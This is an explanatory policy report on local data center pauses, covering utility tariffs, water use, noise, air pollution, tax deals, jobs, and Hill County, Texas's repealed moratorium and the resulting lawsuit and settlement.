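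Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, they accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centers, according to Utility Dive. Customers may therefore pay for demand that never arrives. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, argued that the utilities' requests implied 32 gigawatts of new data centers in PJM by 2028. They would cost nearly $1 trillion to build at its estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt.

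Utilities have since lowered some of their forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to cover data center growth, but analysts at Jefferies said it could now need as little as 630 MW (Howland 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its next auction, warning that it could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

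*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas with a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The model found the cheapest mix of new plants, batteries and lines, then calculated the effect on households from May to October. With 2023 weather, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $20 a month for a home that uses 1,200 kWh a month. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest.

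The result varied from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather data. It fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed gas plants beside the data centers. Zhou and colleagues assume that companies build every announced project and run it at about 90% of capacity, so they do not present the increase as a forecast. An official also can't calculate one project's effect from its share of the 38.9 gigawatts, because the increase isn't proportional to load. The wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents with a quarter of the load and 1.12 cents with all of it.

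Judging by the model, a local pause can probably do little about wholesale prices. The researchers placed the same 5 gigawatts of demand at six sites in Texas. Once the model had added the necessary plants and lines, average wholesale prices rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh, whichever site they used. The yearly cost of those additions varied much more, from $137 million near Austin to $252 million near Childress. If a county turns a project away and the developer builds it elsewhere on the Texas grid, the county's residents will still pay roughly the same increase in wholesale prices. The county would avoid the new power lines and other direct effects of having the project nearby.

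### What a large-load tariff covers

Under a large-load tariff, the customer reserves capacity, usually in amounts that increase over several years, and signs a long contract with a minimum bill. These terms address the risk that a utility builds infrastructure for a data center that then uses less power than expected or closes. Many tariffs also require collateral and charge a fee for leaving early.

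Dominion Energy's new GS-5 rate in Virginia takes effect in January 2027 for customers of 25 MW or more. It has a four-year ramp-up, a 14-year minimum contract and minimum charges based on reserved capacity. Feng and colleagues calculated that the rate's demand charges, which depend on a customer's peak use, average about $244 per kilowatt a year.

Suppose a data center reserves 100 MW at that price but uses only 40 MW. Without a minimum, it would pay $9.8 million a year in demand charges. If the tariff charged for at least 80% of reserved capacity, it would pay $19.5 million. The 80% is an example, and an official can find the actual figure in the local tariff.

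*Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026) counted 65 such tariffs and service rules in 33 states by November 2025. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) calls the newest tariffs the strongest legal tool for protecting customers from the cost of failed projects. But Feng and colleagues found no minimum bill in the standard rate of Oncor, which delivers power in Texas, or in Georgia Power's long-standing rate for large customers. Georgia regulators have, however, added minimum billing rules for new large loads.

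Some evidence suggests that these commitments discourage speculative projects. AEP Ohio's tariff requires a 12-year contract and collateral from customers without strong credit, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025). After regulators approved the tariff, the utility cut its forecast of large new loads from 30 gigawatts to 13, Utility Dive reported. Ohio manufacturers say the lower forecast is still too high.

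Even a strong tariff leaves some costs uncovered:

- **Wholesale prices.** A minimum bill pays for the utility's equipment, but it does not compensate other customers if the data center pushes up the market price of power.
- **Shared transmission.** Consumer advocates from five states said that a federal order on large loads in PJM had not addressed who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. In the Texas model, the increase for households rose from 1.64 to 1.87 cents when data centers did not count toward the peak demand used to divide transmission costs.
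- **The years after the contract.** A power line can last for decades, while a company can move its computing elsewhere. Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* reports collateral requirements of up to $1.5 million per MW, which would be about $1.85 billion for a 1,235 MW project. Collateral helps only while the utility still holds it.
- **Smaller projects.** A 24 MW data center would fall below a 25 MW threshold.

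A town council usually cannot change the tariff, because state regulators approve the rates of investor-owned utilities. The council can submit comments in the rate case or make its support for a project depend on the terms. A city that owns its electric utility often has more control.

### What "water use" means

Withdrawal is the water a data center takes from a river, an aquifer or the town's pipes. Consumption is the part it does not return, mainly because the water evaporates. A town's pumps and treatment plant have to meet the full withdrawal on the hottest day. The long-term effect on an aquifer depends more on consumption and on where any returned water goes.

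Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Evaporative cooling does this by turning water into vapor. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the equipment, so it needs little new water inside the building. But a developer's promise of "closed-loop cooling" doesn't establish how much water the site will use, because that also depends on how the heat leaves the loop. A site with dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, uses very little water, while one with an evaporative cooling tower can use as much as a site without a closed loop.

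Dry cooling usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather. Generating that electricity may also use water, since most coal, nuclear and gas plants with steam turbines use water for cooling. Wind and solar farms use almost none. The power plant may be in another county and draw on a different river, so an official should count its water use separately from the data center's demand on the town's supply.

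There is little research on the local effect. A revised version of the county study by Alvarez and colleagues found a sustained increase in withdrawals for public water supplies after data centers grew. The counties also gained jobs and businesses, so part of the increase may have come from other new users.

### A worked water example

A 100 MW data center running at 80% of capacity would produce 1.92 million kWh of heat a day. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kWh of heat, so if the site removed all its heat by evaporation, it would evaporate about 770,000 gallons a day.

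A cooling tower also has to drain some water, because minerals build up as the rest evaporates. If it drains one gallon for every three that evaporate, the site would withdraw about 1.02 million gallons a day. It would consume 770,000 gallons of that and send the other 250,000 or so to the sewer system, which also needs enough capacity for it.

If the nearby town has 10,000 people who each use 100 gallons a day, it uses 1 million gallons a day in total. If its treatment plant can produce 1.5 million, the town has 500,000 gallons a day to spare, and the data center would need twice that. With dry coolers, the data center might need only a few thousand gallons a day for restrooms and maintenance, which the town could easily supply.

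The power plants would use water in either case. If a gas plant consumes 200 gallons per MWh, supplying this data center would take another 384,000 gallons a day. If dry cooling raised the data center's electricity use by 10%, the power plant would use an additional 38,000 gallons a day, but the data center would take about 1 million fewer gallons a day from the town's supply.

The evaporative figure is close to a worst case, since many data centers can use outside air for part of the year. An annual average can therefore understate peak demand. A site that uses 180 million gallons a year averages about 500,000 a day, but it might need 1 million on an August day, when residents are also watering their lawns. At the scale of the Hill County project, full evaporative cooling would require about 12.6 million gallons a day, far more than a small town could normally provide.

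### Figures to request from an applicant

All the figures should describe the same design on the same day. Otherwise, an applicant could give the low water use of dry cooling alongside the low electricity use of evaporative cooling. The council should also ask the electric and water utilities to confirm the figures in writing. It can later require disclosure in its permanent rules.

| Figure | What the council can check |
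|---|---|
| Maximum power draw in MW, for each phase and at full size | Whether the application covers the whole project or only its first building |
| Expected average load, as a percentage of the maximum | Yearly electricity use and comparisons with homes |
| Reserved capacity, minimum bill, contract length, collateral and exit fee | What the utility can recover if the data center closes or uses less power |
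| Cost of each new line, substation and power plant, with the share that the applicant will pay | How much other customers may have to cover |
| Capacity and fuel of any power plant on the site | How much power will come from the grid, and whether the plant needs water |
| Cooling method inside the building and method of releasing heat outdoors | Whether a "closed-loop" system still evaporates water |
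| Water withdrawn on the hottest day and over a full year | Demand on the town's pumps and treatment plant |
| Water consumed and water sent to the sewer | Effect on the source and on sewage capacity |
| Water source, with the utility's spare capacity on its busiest day | Whether the town can supply the project without expanding |
| Cuts in water use that the applicant will accept in a drought | Whether residents would face restrictions first |

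## Checking claims about noise, air pollution, taxes and jobs

Good evidence shows that gas turbines without modern controls add to air pollution, that large data centers can bring in a lot of tax revenue, and that they create few permanent jobs for their cost. The amount of noise that reaches a house depends on the site, and the amount of tax revenue the county keeps depends on the deal. Researchers lack good data on whether the noise makes neighbors ill.

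### Why a hum can pass a noise limit

Decibels (dB) measure sound on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy. Most people hear that as roughly twice as loud. Compared with one fan, two identical fans are 3 dB louder and a hundred are 20 dB louder.

Most local limits use A-weighted decibels (dBA), which allow for the ear's lower sensitivity to deep sounds. A-weighting subtracts about 26 dB from a low hum at 63 hertz, so a 70 dB hum would register as only 44 dBA and pass a 55 dBA limit. C-weighting (dBC) subtracts less than 1 dB, so the same hum would register as about 69 dBC. Acentech, an acoustics firm, notes that people often find a tone or a very deep sound worse than ordinary noise at the same level. Officials should therefore ask for both readings. Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound*, a city guide, adds that a decibel figure means little without the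 place of measurement, such as a home or a property line.

In open air, sound from a small source falls by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A generator that measures 70 dB at 100 feet would measure 64 dB at 200 feet and 46 dB at 1,600 feet. Close to a long row of fans, the level may fall by only 3 dB per doubling. Air and walls reduce high-pitched sound more than low-pitched sound, so the low hum carries farthest. EESI, an environmental policy group, reports that people can hear data centers for hundreds of feet, while BGR's *How Far Away Can You Hear AI Data Centers?* puts the range of the hum at miles. Sites differ enough that an official needs a noise model of the actual project.

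That model should include any power plant on the site. According to the Acoustical Society of America's *Helping Noisy Data Centers Fit Into Residential Neighborhoods*, on-site generation is often at least as loud as the data center itself. Barriers and thick walls can reduce the noise.

### What measurements near homes found

Nelson (2025), in *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, reported several days of sound readings in a neighborhood near a data center in Prince William County, Virginia. A-weighted levels mostly rose and fell with traffic, but C-weighted levels sometimes did not, which suggested that the data center was producing low-frequency noise. It seemed to add 2 to 4 dB to low-frequency traffic noise without exceeding the county's criteria. A steady 55-hertz tone was probably audible indoors, and Nelson considered it potentially annoying.

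The worst low-frequency noise apparently came from a rail yard, which produced a 90-hertz tone far above the limit on weekday mornings from about 3 a.m. Nelson concluded that a single spot reading, which is the method in the county's ordinance, could not separate the data center's noise from traffic noise. To prove how much noise a data center adds, a town would need readings over several days, preferably including some from before construction. The results were preliminary and came from one neighborhood, where residents had already lived through louder noise.

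Neighbors of other data centers have reported headaches, vertigo and poor sleep. According to *Low Frequency Concerns* (2025), a document from Perry Village, Ohio, the World Health Organization recognizes in its guidelines that low-frequency noise can disturb sleep at high levels, but the guidelines do not include research on data centers. Research on other kinds of noise therefore gives some support to the complaints about sleep. There is little direct evidence for or against claims that data centers cause illness.

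### Backup diesel generators

Most data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts. Each generator typically produces 2 to 3 MW, according to *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), so a 100 MW site might need 40 or more. State regulators usually permit them as emergency equipment that operators may run for tests and outages. The permit's yearly emissions limit is often far above what the site actually emits.

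Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University compared permitted and actual emissions from generators at 138 data centers in Northern Virginia. VCU News' *Northern Virginia data center air pollution rivals power plant emissions* reports that the generators emitted about 4% to 7% of what their permits allowed. They still produced 11% of the nitrogen oxides from the region's fixed sources, such as power plants. That share would reach 74% if every data center emitted as much as its permit allows. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Cars and trucks emitted far more pollution in the region than data centers did.

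The Data Center Coalition cites a 2024 legislative study that called backup generators a "relatively small contributor to regional air pollution," according to Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026). The university's figures are consistent with that, but they also support residents' concerns about what the permits allow. In January, the US Department of Energy let a grid operator ask data centers to run their generators during a winter storm. Repeated requests like this would raise emissions.

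Newer equipment that uses selective catalytic reduction (SCR) can remove most of the nitrogen oxides from generator exhaust. In April 2026, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality made SCR or an equivalent the presumed standard for new data center generators.

### Gas turbines that run every day

Some developers install gas turbines because a grid connection could take years. The turbines run day and night, so their pollution controls matter more than those on a backup generator.

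The Vantage VA2 data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, has eight turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions. Together, the turbines emitted 27 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2025, according to Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA) Response to Health Impact Claims* (2026). The site's diesel generators emitted another 17.7 tons, although they ran only for emergencies, maintenance and tests.

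*Analyzing air pollution health economic risks from AI data centers*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that a study for the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group, estimated the health damage from VA2 at $53 million to $99 million a year. Virginia DEQ objected that the study assumed the maximum permitted emissions. Actual emissions in 2025 were 69% of the limit for fine particles and 47% for nitrogen oxides. If damage is proportional to emissions, using the actual figures would lower the estimate by roughly a third to a half.

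DEQ also objected to the study's air pollution model, InMAP. At one location near a different project, InMAP had predicted at least five times as much fine-particle pollution as the regulator's preferred method. That comparison didn't include a measurement to show which model was right. Dividing the estimate by five as well would leave about $5 million to $14 million a year.

DEQ's air monitoring evidence is weaker. DEQ noted that fine-particle levels at the nearest monitor fell in 2024, the year the turbines started, but smoke from Canadian wildfires had raised the 2023 levels. A site can also meet its permit and still add to health risks, and the Piedmont Environmental Council (2026) replied that DEQ had addressed legal compliance rather than health.

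The clearest measured effect comes from Southaven, Mississippi, where a fleet of turbines powers Colossus 2, a data center owned by SpaceXAI. Mississippi classified turbines that would stay less than 12 months as mobile sources, which let them run without the permits and emission limits that apply to a power plant. The permanent plant under construction at the site must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and continuous emissions monitoring.

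*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with readings from the same days and hours in the two previous years. The amount in the air column within 5 kilometers of the site rose by about half. The increase followed the wind and grew as more turbines arrived, and neither nearby power plants nor earlier construction explained it. About 116,000 people lived in the resulting hotspot, two-thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee.

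Qiang and colleagues then estimated that the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million in damages. Turbines without SCR produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides, and fitting them with SCR would prevent about 88% of the deaths. The death estimate is less certain than the satellite finding because it relies on calculated emissions and on InMAP, the model that Virginia DEQ criticized. A second model gave 6.0 deaths, and a different assumption about how particles affect mortality gave 8.5. All these estimates exclude asthma, ozone and particles that the turbines emit directly.

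Turbines had a less visible effect at Colossus 1, the company's earlier data center in Memphis. *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, by University of Memphis researchers Jia, Titu and Batbaatar, reports a model estimate that turbines would raise fine-particle levels by about 1%. Satellite data showed no significant change, and two days of ground measurements broadly matched the model. However, the model used emissions figures reported by the company, and the neighborhoods closest to the site had no permanent monitors. The Southaven fleet was also far larger, at about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026, and most of its power came from turbines without SCR.

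An official should therefore ask how many turbines a project will use, whether each has SCR and how long each will stay. A turbine may be called "temporary" even if the site uses turbines for much longer, since new units can replace old ones. At Southaven, turbines will have been on the site for nearly two years because new ones kept arriving.

### What counties gained and gave up in taxes

Virginia counties tax the computers inside a data center as well as the building. Loudoun County taxes equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value and real estate at $0.805, according to Blue Ridge Leader. The county administrator said data centers generated 38% of the county's general fund revenue, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). Prince William County projected $549.7 million from data centers for the 2027 fiscal year, or about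 28% of general fund tax revenue, Potomac Local (2026) reported.

Even with that money, a homeowner's bill can rise. Property tax on the average home was due to go up by $141 in Loudoun and $181 in Prince William because home values had increased, though it might have risen more without data centers. Louisa County, also in Virginia, used new revenue to cut its personal property tax rate by 15%, from $2.43 to $2.07 per $100, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

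Relying on data centers for tax revenue also carries a risk, because servers lose taxable value quickly and their owners may delay replacing them. Loudoun's proposed fiscal 2026 budget put $47.7 million toward its reserve fund for swings in data center revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

Incentives can take away much of the tax revenue from a data center. In Spartanburg County, South Carolina, the company Valara can limit the tax bill for its $2.8 billion data center to $2 million a year for 40 years, or $80 million in total. A state senator said another Spartanburg project, which opponents defeated, would have paid $60 million to $70 million a year even after a discount, according to States Newsroom's *SC data centers received $828K in tax breaks* (2026). If that estimate was right, the defeated project would have paid more in two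 years than Valara will pay in 40.

South Carolina also exempts some data centers from sales tax on electricity, computers and software. To qualify, a company must invest at least $50 million and employ at least 25 people. The exemption cost about $828,300 in the last fiscal year. An error had made that figure look a thousand times larger until the state corrected it. At the state's 6% rate, the exemption covered only about $14 million of purchases, so its cost could grow quickly once large campuses start buying servers. Such state tax breaks can also reduce local governments' sales tax revenue, according to Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026).

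### Could one data center slash taxes in Chester County?

Before Chester County, South Carolina, passed its pause, county administrator Brian Hester said a data center of under 100 MW could bring in $30 million to $40 million a year, compared with a general fund of $36 million. "It could be so impactful that you could reduce people's taxes by large percentages," he said in WSOC-TV's *County weighs data center moratorium, potential economic benefits* (2026).

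The county had no applications, so there was no project to check. For comparison, all its existing fee-in-lieu agreements brought in about $10.4 million a year, according to the minutes of the Chester County Council (2025). The county shares that money with the school district and fire districts.

A worked example can show what the claim requires. It assumes:

- The data center draws 100 MW and costs $3 billion, in line with the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt. Buildings and fixed systems account for $1 billion and servers for $2 billion.
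- The buildings keep their taxable value for ten years. Servers are taxable at 100% of their cost in the first year, then 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The company replaces them at the same cost in year six.
- Local bodies together charge 40 cents per dollar of assessed value. South Carolina assesses only part of a property's value. Without an agreement, the example uses 6% for the buildings and 10.5% for the servers.
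- With an agreement, everything is assessed at 4%, the rate for a home whose owner lives in it. A proposed agreement for a $3 billion data center in Spartanburg would have offered a homeowner's rate, according to Hensley and Atkinson (2026), in *Contentious Spartanburg data center passes next hurdle after rancorous public hearing*.
- The county keeps 35% of the revenue. It spends $5 million on roads and fire equipment at the start and $1 million a year on extra services.

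The tax rate, the county's share and its costs are illustrative, and an official should replace them with local figures. The example ignores inflation and sales tax.

| Terms | Paid to all local bodies over ten years | County's share | County's net revenue after costs | Net per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $744 million | $260 million | $245 million | $24.5 million |
| Everything assessed at 4% | $352 million | $123 million | $108 million | $10.8 million |
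| Assessed at 4%, servers exempt | $160 million | $56 million | $41 million | $4.1 million |
| Payments capped at $2 million a year, as for Valara | $20 million | $7 million | −$8 million | −$0.8 million |

With the 4% agreement, the data center would pay an average of $35 million a year, within Hester's range. But the county would net only about $11 million, equal to 30% of its general fund. To come close to doubling its budget, the county would have to keep nearly all the money, leaving little for schools and fire districts.

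A large tax cut would still be possible. If county property taxes raised $18 million a year, for example, the net revenue could replace 60% of them. A homeowner's total bill would fall by a smaller percentage because other local bodies also levy taxes. The county's share would fall from $16.8 million in the first year to $7.8 million in the fifth, so a tax cut based on the first year would leave the county short of money in later years.

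Hester's claim is therefore plausible for a data center full of expensive, taxable servers, but it depends on an agreement that nobody had negotiated. Chester County held its first public workshop on data centers on 28 September (WSOC-TV, 2026, *Chester County to host first workshop on data center development*). Residents there could reasonably ask which local bodies would receive the $30 million to $40 million. An official in Effingham County, Georgia, made a similar claim in September, saying that a 3.2-gigawatt OpenAI project could cut property tax bills significantly (Jarrett, 2026, *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*).

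### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

A large data center employs far more people during construction than in operation. When Louisiana announced Meta's $10 billion campus in Richland Parish in December 2024, the state expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent employees. Meta planned about 2 gigawatts of capacity, so the project would create roughly one permanent job per 4 megawatts, or per $20 million invested. These were forecasts, and the campus has since grown.

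At the same ratio, a 100 MW data center would have 25 permanent jobs, just enough to qualify for South Carolina's sales tax exemption. A smaller site may need more workers per megawatt, since it still needs guards and technicians on every shift. Factories usually create far more jobs for the money. Wilson's *Council Oks Data Center Moratorium, Tax Incentives for 2 New Industries* reports a promise of 217 jobs from a $215.56 million wood-products plant in Anderson County, South Carolina, or about one job per $1 million. The council approved tax incentives for the plant at the meeting where it gave final approval to a pause on data centers.

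Counting only a data center's own staff leaves out electricians, suppliers and other local businesses. The county study by Alvarez and colleagues found gains in wages and in jobs, including construction jobs, according to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026). House prices also rose, which helps owners but makes it harder for others to buy. The study's data stop in 2020, so these results may not apply to the largest AI campuses.

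A council comparing job promises should ask for construction jobs in worker-years. Employing 1,000 people for two years provides 2,000 worker-years of work, not 2,000 permanent jobs. The council should also ask how many permanent workers the company will employ directly, what they will earn and whether the tax agreement lets the county recover money if the company does not create the promised jobs.

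## Establishing the legal power to pause: Hill and Hood counties in Texas

A court can strike down a data center pause that a local government had no legal power to pass, however good the reasons for it, and the developer may also seek money. In Texas, Hill County passed a pause against its attorney's advice and later paid $100,000 toward a developer's legal fees. Hood County's commissioners twice voted down a pause after lawyers advised that they couldn't pass one, but developers still sued over how the county handled their plans.

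### Why Texas cities can zone and most counties cannot

A Texas city with home rule can pass a law to protect health or safety unless state or federal law forbids it, but a county has only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives it, plus any it needs to carry those out. RCM Hill relied on this rule in its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint*, citing *State v. Hollins*, a 2020 Texas Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, an unwritten power must be "indispensable" to a written one, and a court with reasonable doubt about a county's power must rule against the county.

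For example, a county may make rules for building and maintaining public roads. A past attorney general concluded that it can therefore require a permit for a new entrance onto a county road. It would be much harder to argue that maintaining a road requires banning a data center half a mile away.

State law lets a few counties zone particular places, such as Padre Island on the Gulf Coast, but most land outside Texas cities has no zoning. Cities have more options. San Marcos has prohibited new data centers through zoning, and several Fort Worth council members have called for a pause, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*. But Hill County Attorney David Holmes told commissioners that even a city could pass at most two three-month moratoriums.

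The closest official guidance for counties is the Office of the Attorney General of Texas' *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023). Franklin County had asked whether it could stop companies from building, operating or even testing sites for large solar farms. The office found no statute that specifically allowed such a moratorium, and then considered the laws that the county had relied on:

- State road laws give counties substantial authority over construction, traffic and heavy trucks on county roads. The office thought a court would probably reject a moratorium that used those laws to reach anything else.
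- A health law lets counties "enforce any law" that is reasonably necessary to protect public health. The office read this as a power to enforce existing health laws, which does not include writing new ones.

Attorney general opinions do not bind Texas courts, although judges often give them weight. This opinion also left open whether a county could base a moratorium on another power.

The opinion also noted that a moratorium usually suspends an existing approval process, and that Franklin County had not identified one. Hill County had the same problem because it had no zoning and required no building permits, which left few applications to stop accepting. The county had to forbid construction directly, which is harder to justify than delaying a permit.

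### Hill County passes a pause

Hill County's commissioners first asked the state for stronger data center regulations and more county authority, in a resolution they passed on 24 April 2026, according to The Lakelander's *Hill County commissioners act on data center concerns* (2026). They also rescinded the county's guidelines for tax abatements.

Commissioner Jim Holcomb then proposed a moratorium. County Judge Shane Brassell, who presides over the commissioners court, said he knew of at least eight planned data centers, mostly by word of mouth. Developers did not have to tell the county about their plans, and many contacted officials only when the moratorium appeared on the agenda.

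On 12 May, commissioners heard nearly four hours of public comments. Holmes warned them that he did not believe they had the power to pass the moratorium, and called the attorney general's solar opinion "very analogous." The Lakelander quoted him as saying, "You're damned if you do and damned if you don't." He expected lawsuits from developers and perhaps the state.

Holcomb and Larry Crumpton voted for the moratorium, Scotty Hawkins and Martin Lake voted against it, and Brassell broke the tie in favor. Hawkins also wanted to stop data centers but thought the moratorium was illegal. It appears to have been the first countywide data center moratorium in Texas.

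The pause applied for up to 12 months to data centers over 1,000 square feet, power plants and large battery storage in the county's unincorporated area. It exempted existing projects, including a data center that Nexus had begun building on 2,000 acres near Hubbard. Officials were to study roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency services during the pause.

Robert Paterson, the land-use planning professor, did not agree with Holmes. He told The Texas Tribune that the state had no good test case, but he thought the county was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and officials had given health and safety reasons for it. Those features would help defend a pause as reasonable, but they do not give the county statutory authority to pass one.

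Some commissioners were also trying to pressure the state. Brassell called the vote "a shot across the bow," and Holcomb hoped state leaders would see it as a plea for regulation. A resolution could have sent the same message without the legal risk, but the state had not acted on the one from April.

### RCM Hill's lawsuit and the $100 million figure

The day after the vote, RCM Hill demanded that the county repeal the moratorium by 20 May. It sued in federal court in Waco on 27 May, naming the county and the three officials who had voted in favor.

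The company planned a 1,235 MW data center called Project Aquila. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres from four landowners for over $80 million, or roughly $100,000 an acre. The county appraisal district valued most of that land at $7,100 an acre.

RCM Hill's most urgent problem was keeping its place in Batch Zero, ERCOT's joint study of large projects. To stay in the study, a developer had to attest that it held every discretionary local approval or didn't need any. RCM Hill had been able to do so because Brassell had signed a letter stating that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The moratorium allowed construction only with a waiver from commissioners, and RCM Hill said the waiver was a new discretionary approval that it did not have.

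The company had to provide the attestation by 10 July and post a deposit of $50,000 per MW, or $61.75 million in total, by 24 July. ERCOT would classify each project on 7 August. Missing Batch Zero would delay Project Aquila by a year or more, according to one passage of the complaint, or by roughly two years according to another.

RCM Hill's formal request for relief leaves the amount of compensation for the court to decide, although news reports often described the case as a $100 million lawsuit. Law360's *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County et al* (2026) lists coverage in which the company "sought more than $100 million in damages." That figure is the company's estimate, in its complaint, of the county's "liabilities and damages," and the company did not show how it calculated it. RCM Hill had spent less than $1 million on the project by then, so most of the estimate must have represented losses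 it expected later.

### The claims about power, fairness and contracts

The complaint has seven counts, some of which repeat the same argument under federal and Texas law. The simplest is that the county acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its lawful power, which would make the moratorium void from the start. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), an alert for developers and investors from the law firm K&L Gates, called this perhaps the strongest argument against county regulation in Texas.

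RCM Hill quoted Brassell saying "it's illegal" before voting for the moratorium, and Holcomb saying "it's against the law." The remarks were embarrassing, but they couldn't determine the county's powers. If a statute had allowed the moratorium, it would have been lawful whatever the commissioners thought.

The remarks mattered more to the due process claim. The Constitution requires fair procedures before a government takes away a protected right, and forbids some extremely arbitrary acts. RCM Hill argued that the waiver process had no deadlines or clear standards, and that knowingly passing an illegal measure "shocks the conscience." The county could have replied that developers spoke at the public meeting, and that governments do not normally owe each affected company a separate hearing before passing a general rule. Courts also rarely find that a land-use decision shocks the conscience.

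The company sought damages from the three officials personally on this claim, but conceded that legislative immunity, which protects lawmakers from being sued over their votes, might cover them. A commissioner considering a pause should still ask the county attorney and the county's insurer about personal liability before voting.

RCM Hill also argued that the moratorium violated the Texas constitution's ban on retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts. It had signed its land contracts between April 2025 and January 2026, before the county proposed any pause. The moratorium restricted what the buyer could do with the land, but it did not change the contracts or stop the landowners from selling. Texas courts weigh the public interest behind a law against the right it affects, so the company would have needed to show more than harm to its deal.

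### Whether a one-year pause is a taking

To win its largest potential award, RCM Hill had to show that the moratorium was a regulatory taking. It argued first that the county had removed all economically viable use of the land. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992), a permanent rule that does this is nearly always a taking.

In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the Court declined to extend that rule to pauses on building. The agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it planned how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that stopping all use of land, even temporarily, was automatically a taking. The Court disagreed, 6–3, reasoning that land keeps value during a pause because the owner may be able to build later. It added that a moratorium of more than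 a year might deserve special skepticism, but set no limit.

Courts instead judge temporary pauses by the factors in Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. In that case, New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of the station, and the Supreme Court found no taking.

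On economic impact, RCM Hill could point to a 93% fall in the value of 800 acres, from $80 million at $100,000 an acre to $5.7 million at $7,100 an acre. The county could answer that this comparison treats a one-year pause as permanent. The landowners could also keep farming during the pause, and RCM Hill did not yet own the land.

The company's better argument was that a temporary pause could have had permanent effects. If the pause had lasted past July, Project Aquila could have lost its place in Batch Zero, and the land contracts might have expired before the next opportunity. But the county repealed the pause after 23 days, leaving RCM Hill 36 days to make the attestation. Its remaining losses would have been harder to prove, including interrupted talks with tenants and lenders, who the company said had lost interest because of the moratorium.

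RCM Hill had a fairly strong case that it reasonably expected to build without new county restrictions. It had worked on the project for 16 months in a county with no zoning, and Brassell had confirmed in a letter that it needed no building permit. The county could reply that Brassell had described the existing rules without promising to keep them. That reply would be more persuasive from a city, because developers can reasonably expect a Texas city to change its zoning. Few would expect a county to start restricting land use without new authority from the state.

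The character of the pause favored the county in some ways, because it applied across the unincorporated area, had an end date and gave officials time to study public safety. RCM Hill argued that the pause unfairly singled out data centers, but it also covered power plants and battery storage.

The company's argument that the pause was illegal could have weakened its claim for compensation. In Lingle v. Chevron (2005), the Supreme Court explained that the takings clause requires payment for otherwise proper government action. If the county had no power to pass the pause, a court might have struck it down without deciding whether the company was owed payment. A company can still plead both arguments and let the court choose.

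RCM Hill also anticipated a repeal. In First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles (1987), the Court held that a government must pay for a temporary taking even if it later withdraws the rule. But the company would have had to prove that a taking occurred during those 23 days, which would have been difficult after Tahoe-Sierra. The county's risk of a $100 million judgment was therefore probably small once it repealed the pause. The risk would have been greater if it had kept the pause through the July deadlines.

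### Repeal and settlement

On 4 June, Lake proposed repealing the moratorium, and all five members voted in favor. Holcomb said he was voting to protect residents from further liability. "We tried," Crumpton said, according to The Lakelander. Another developer, Abbott Land Holdings, had asked for a waiver for a 270-acre project, but the repeal made its request unnecessary.

Holmes told commissioners on 9 June that RCM Hill had still given no sign of dropping its lawsuit, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company withdrew the suit in mid-July under a settlement in which the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees. Brassell said the money would come from a contingency fund and would not reduce county services, according to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*.

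The settlement left undecided whether Texas counties have broad authority to halt projects. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) suggests that the rushed repeal "appears to validate" the claim that they do not. That is a reasonable prediction of how a court would have ruled, since the county's own attorney agreed. But a county might also repeal a lawful measure to avoid an expensive case. A company that wins a federal civil rights claim can usually recover its legal fees, so the county's bill would have grown the longer it fought.

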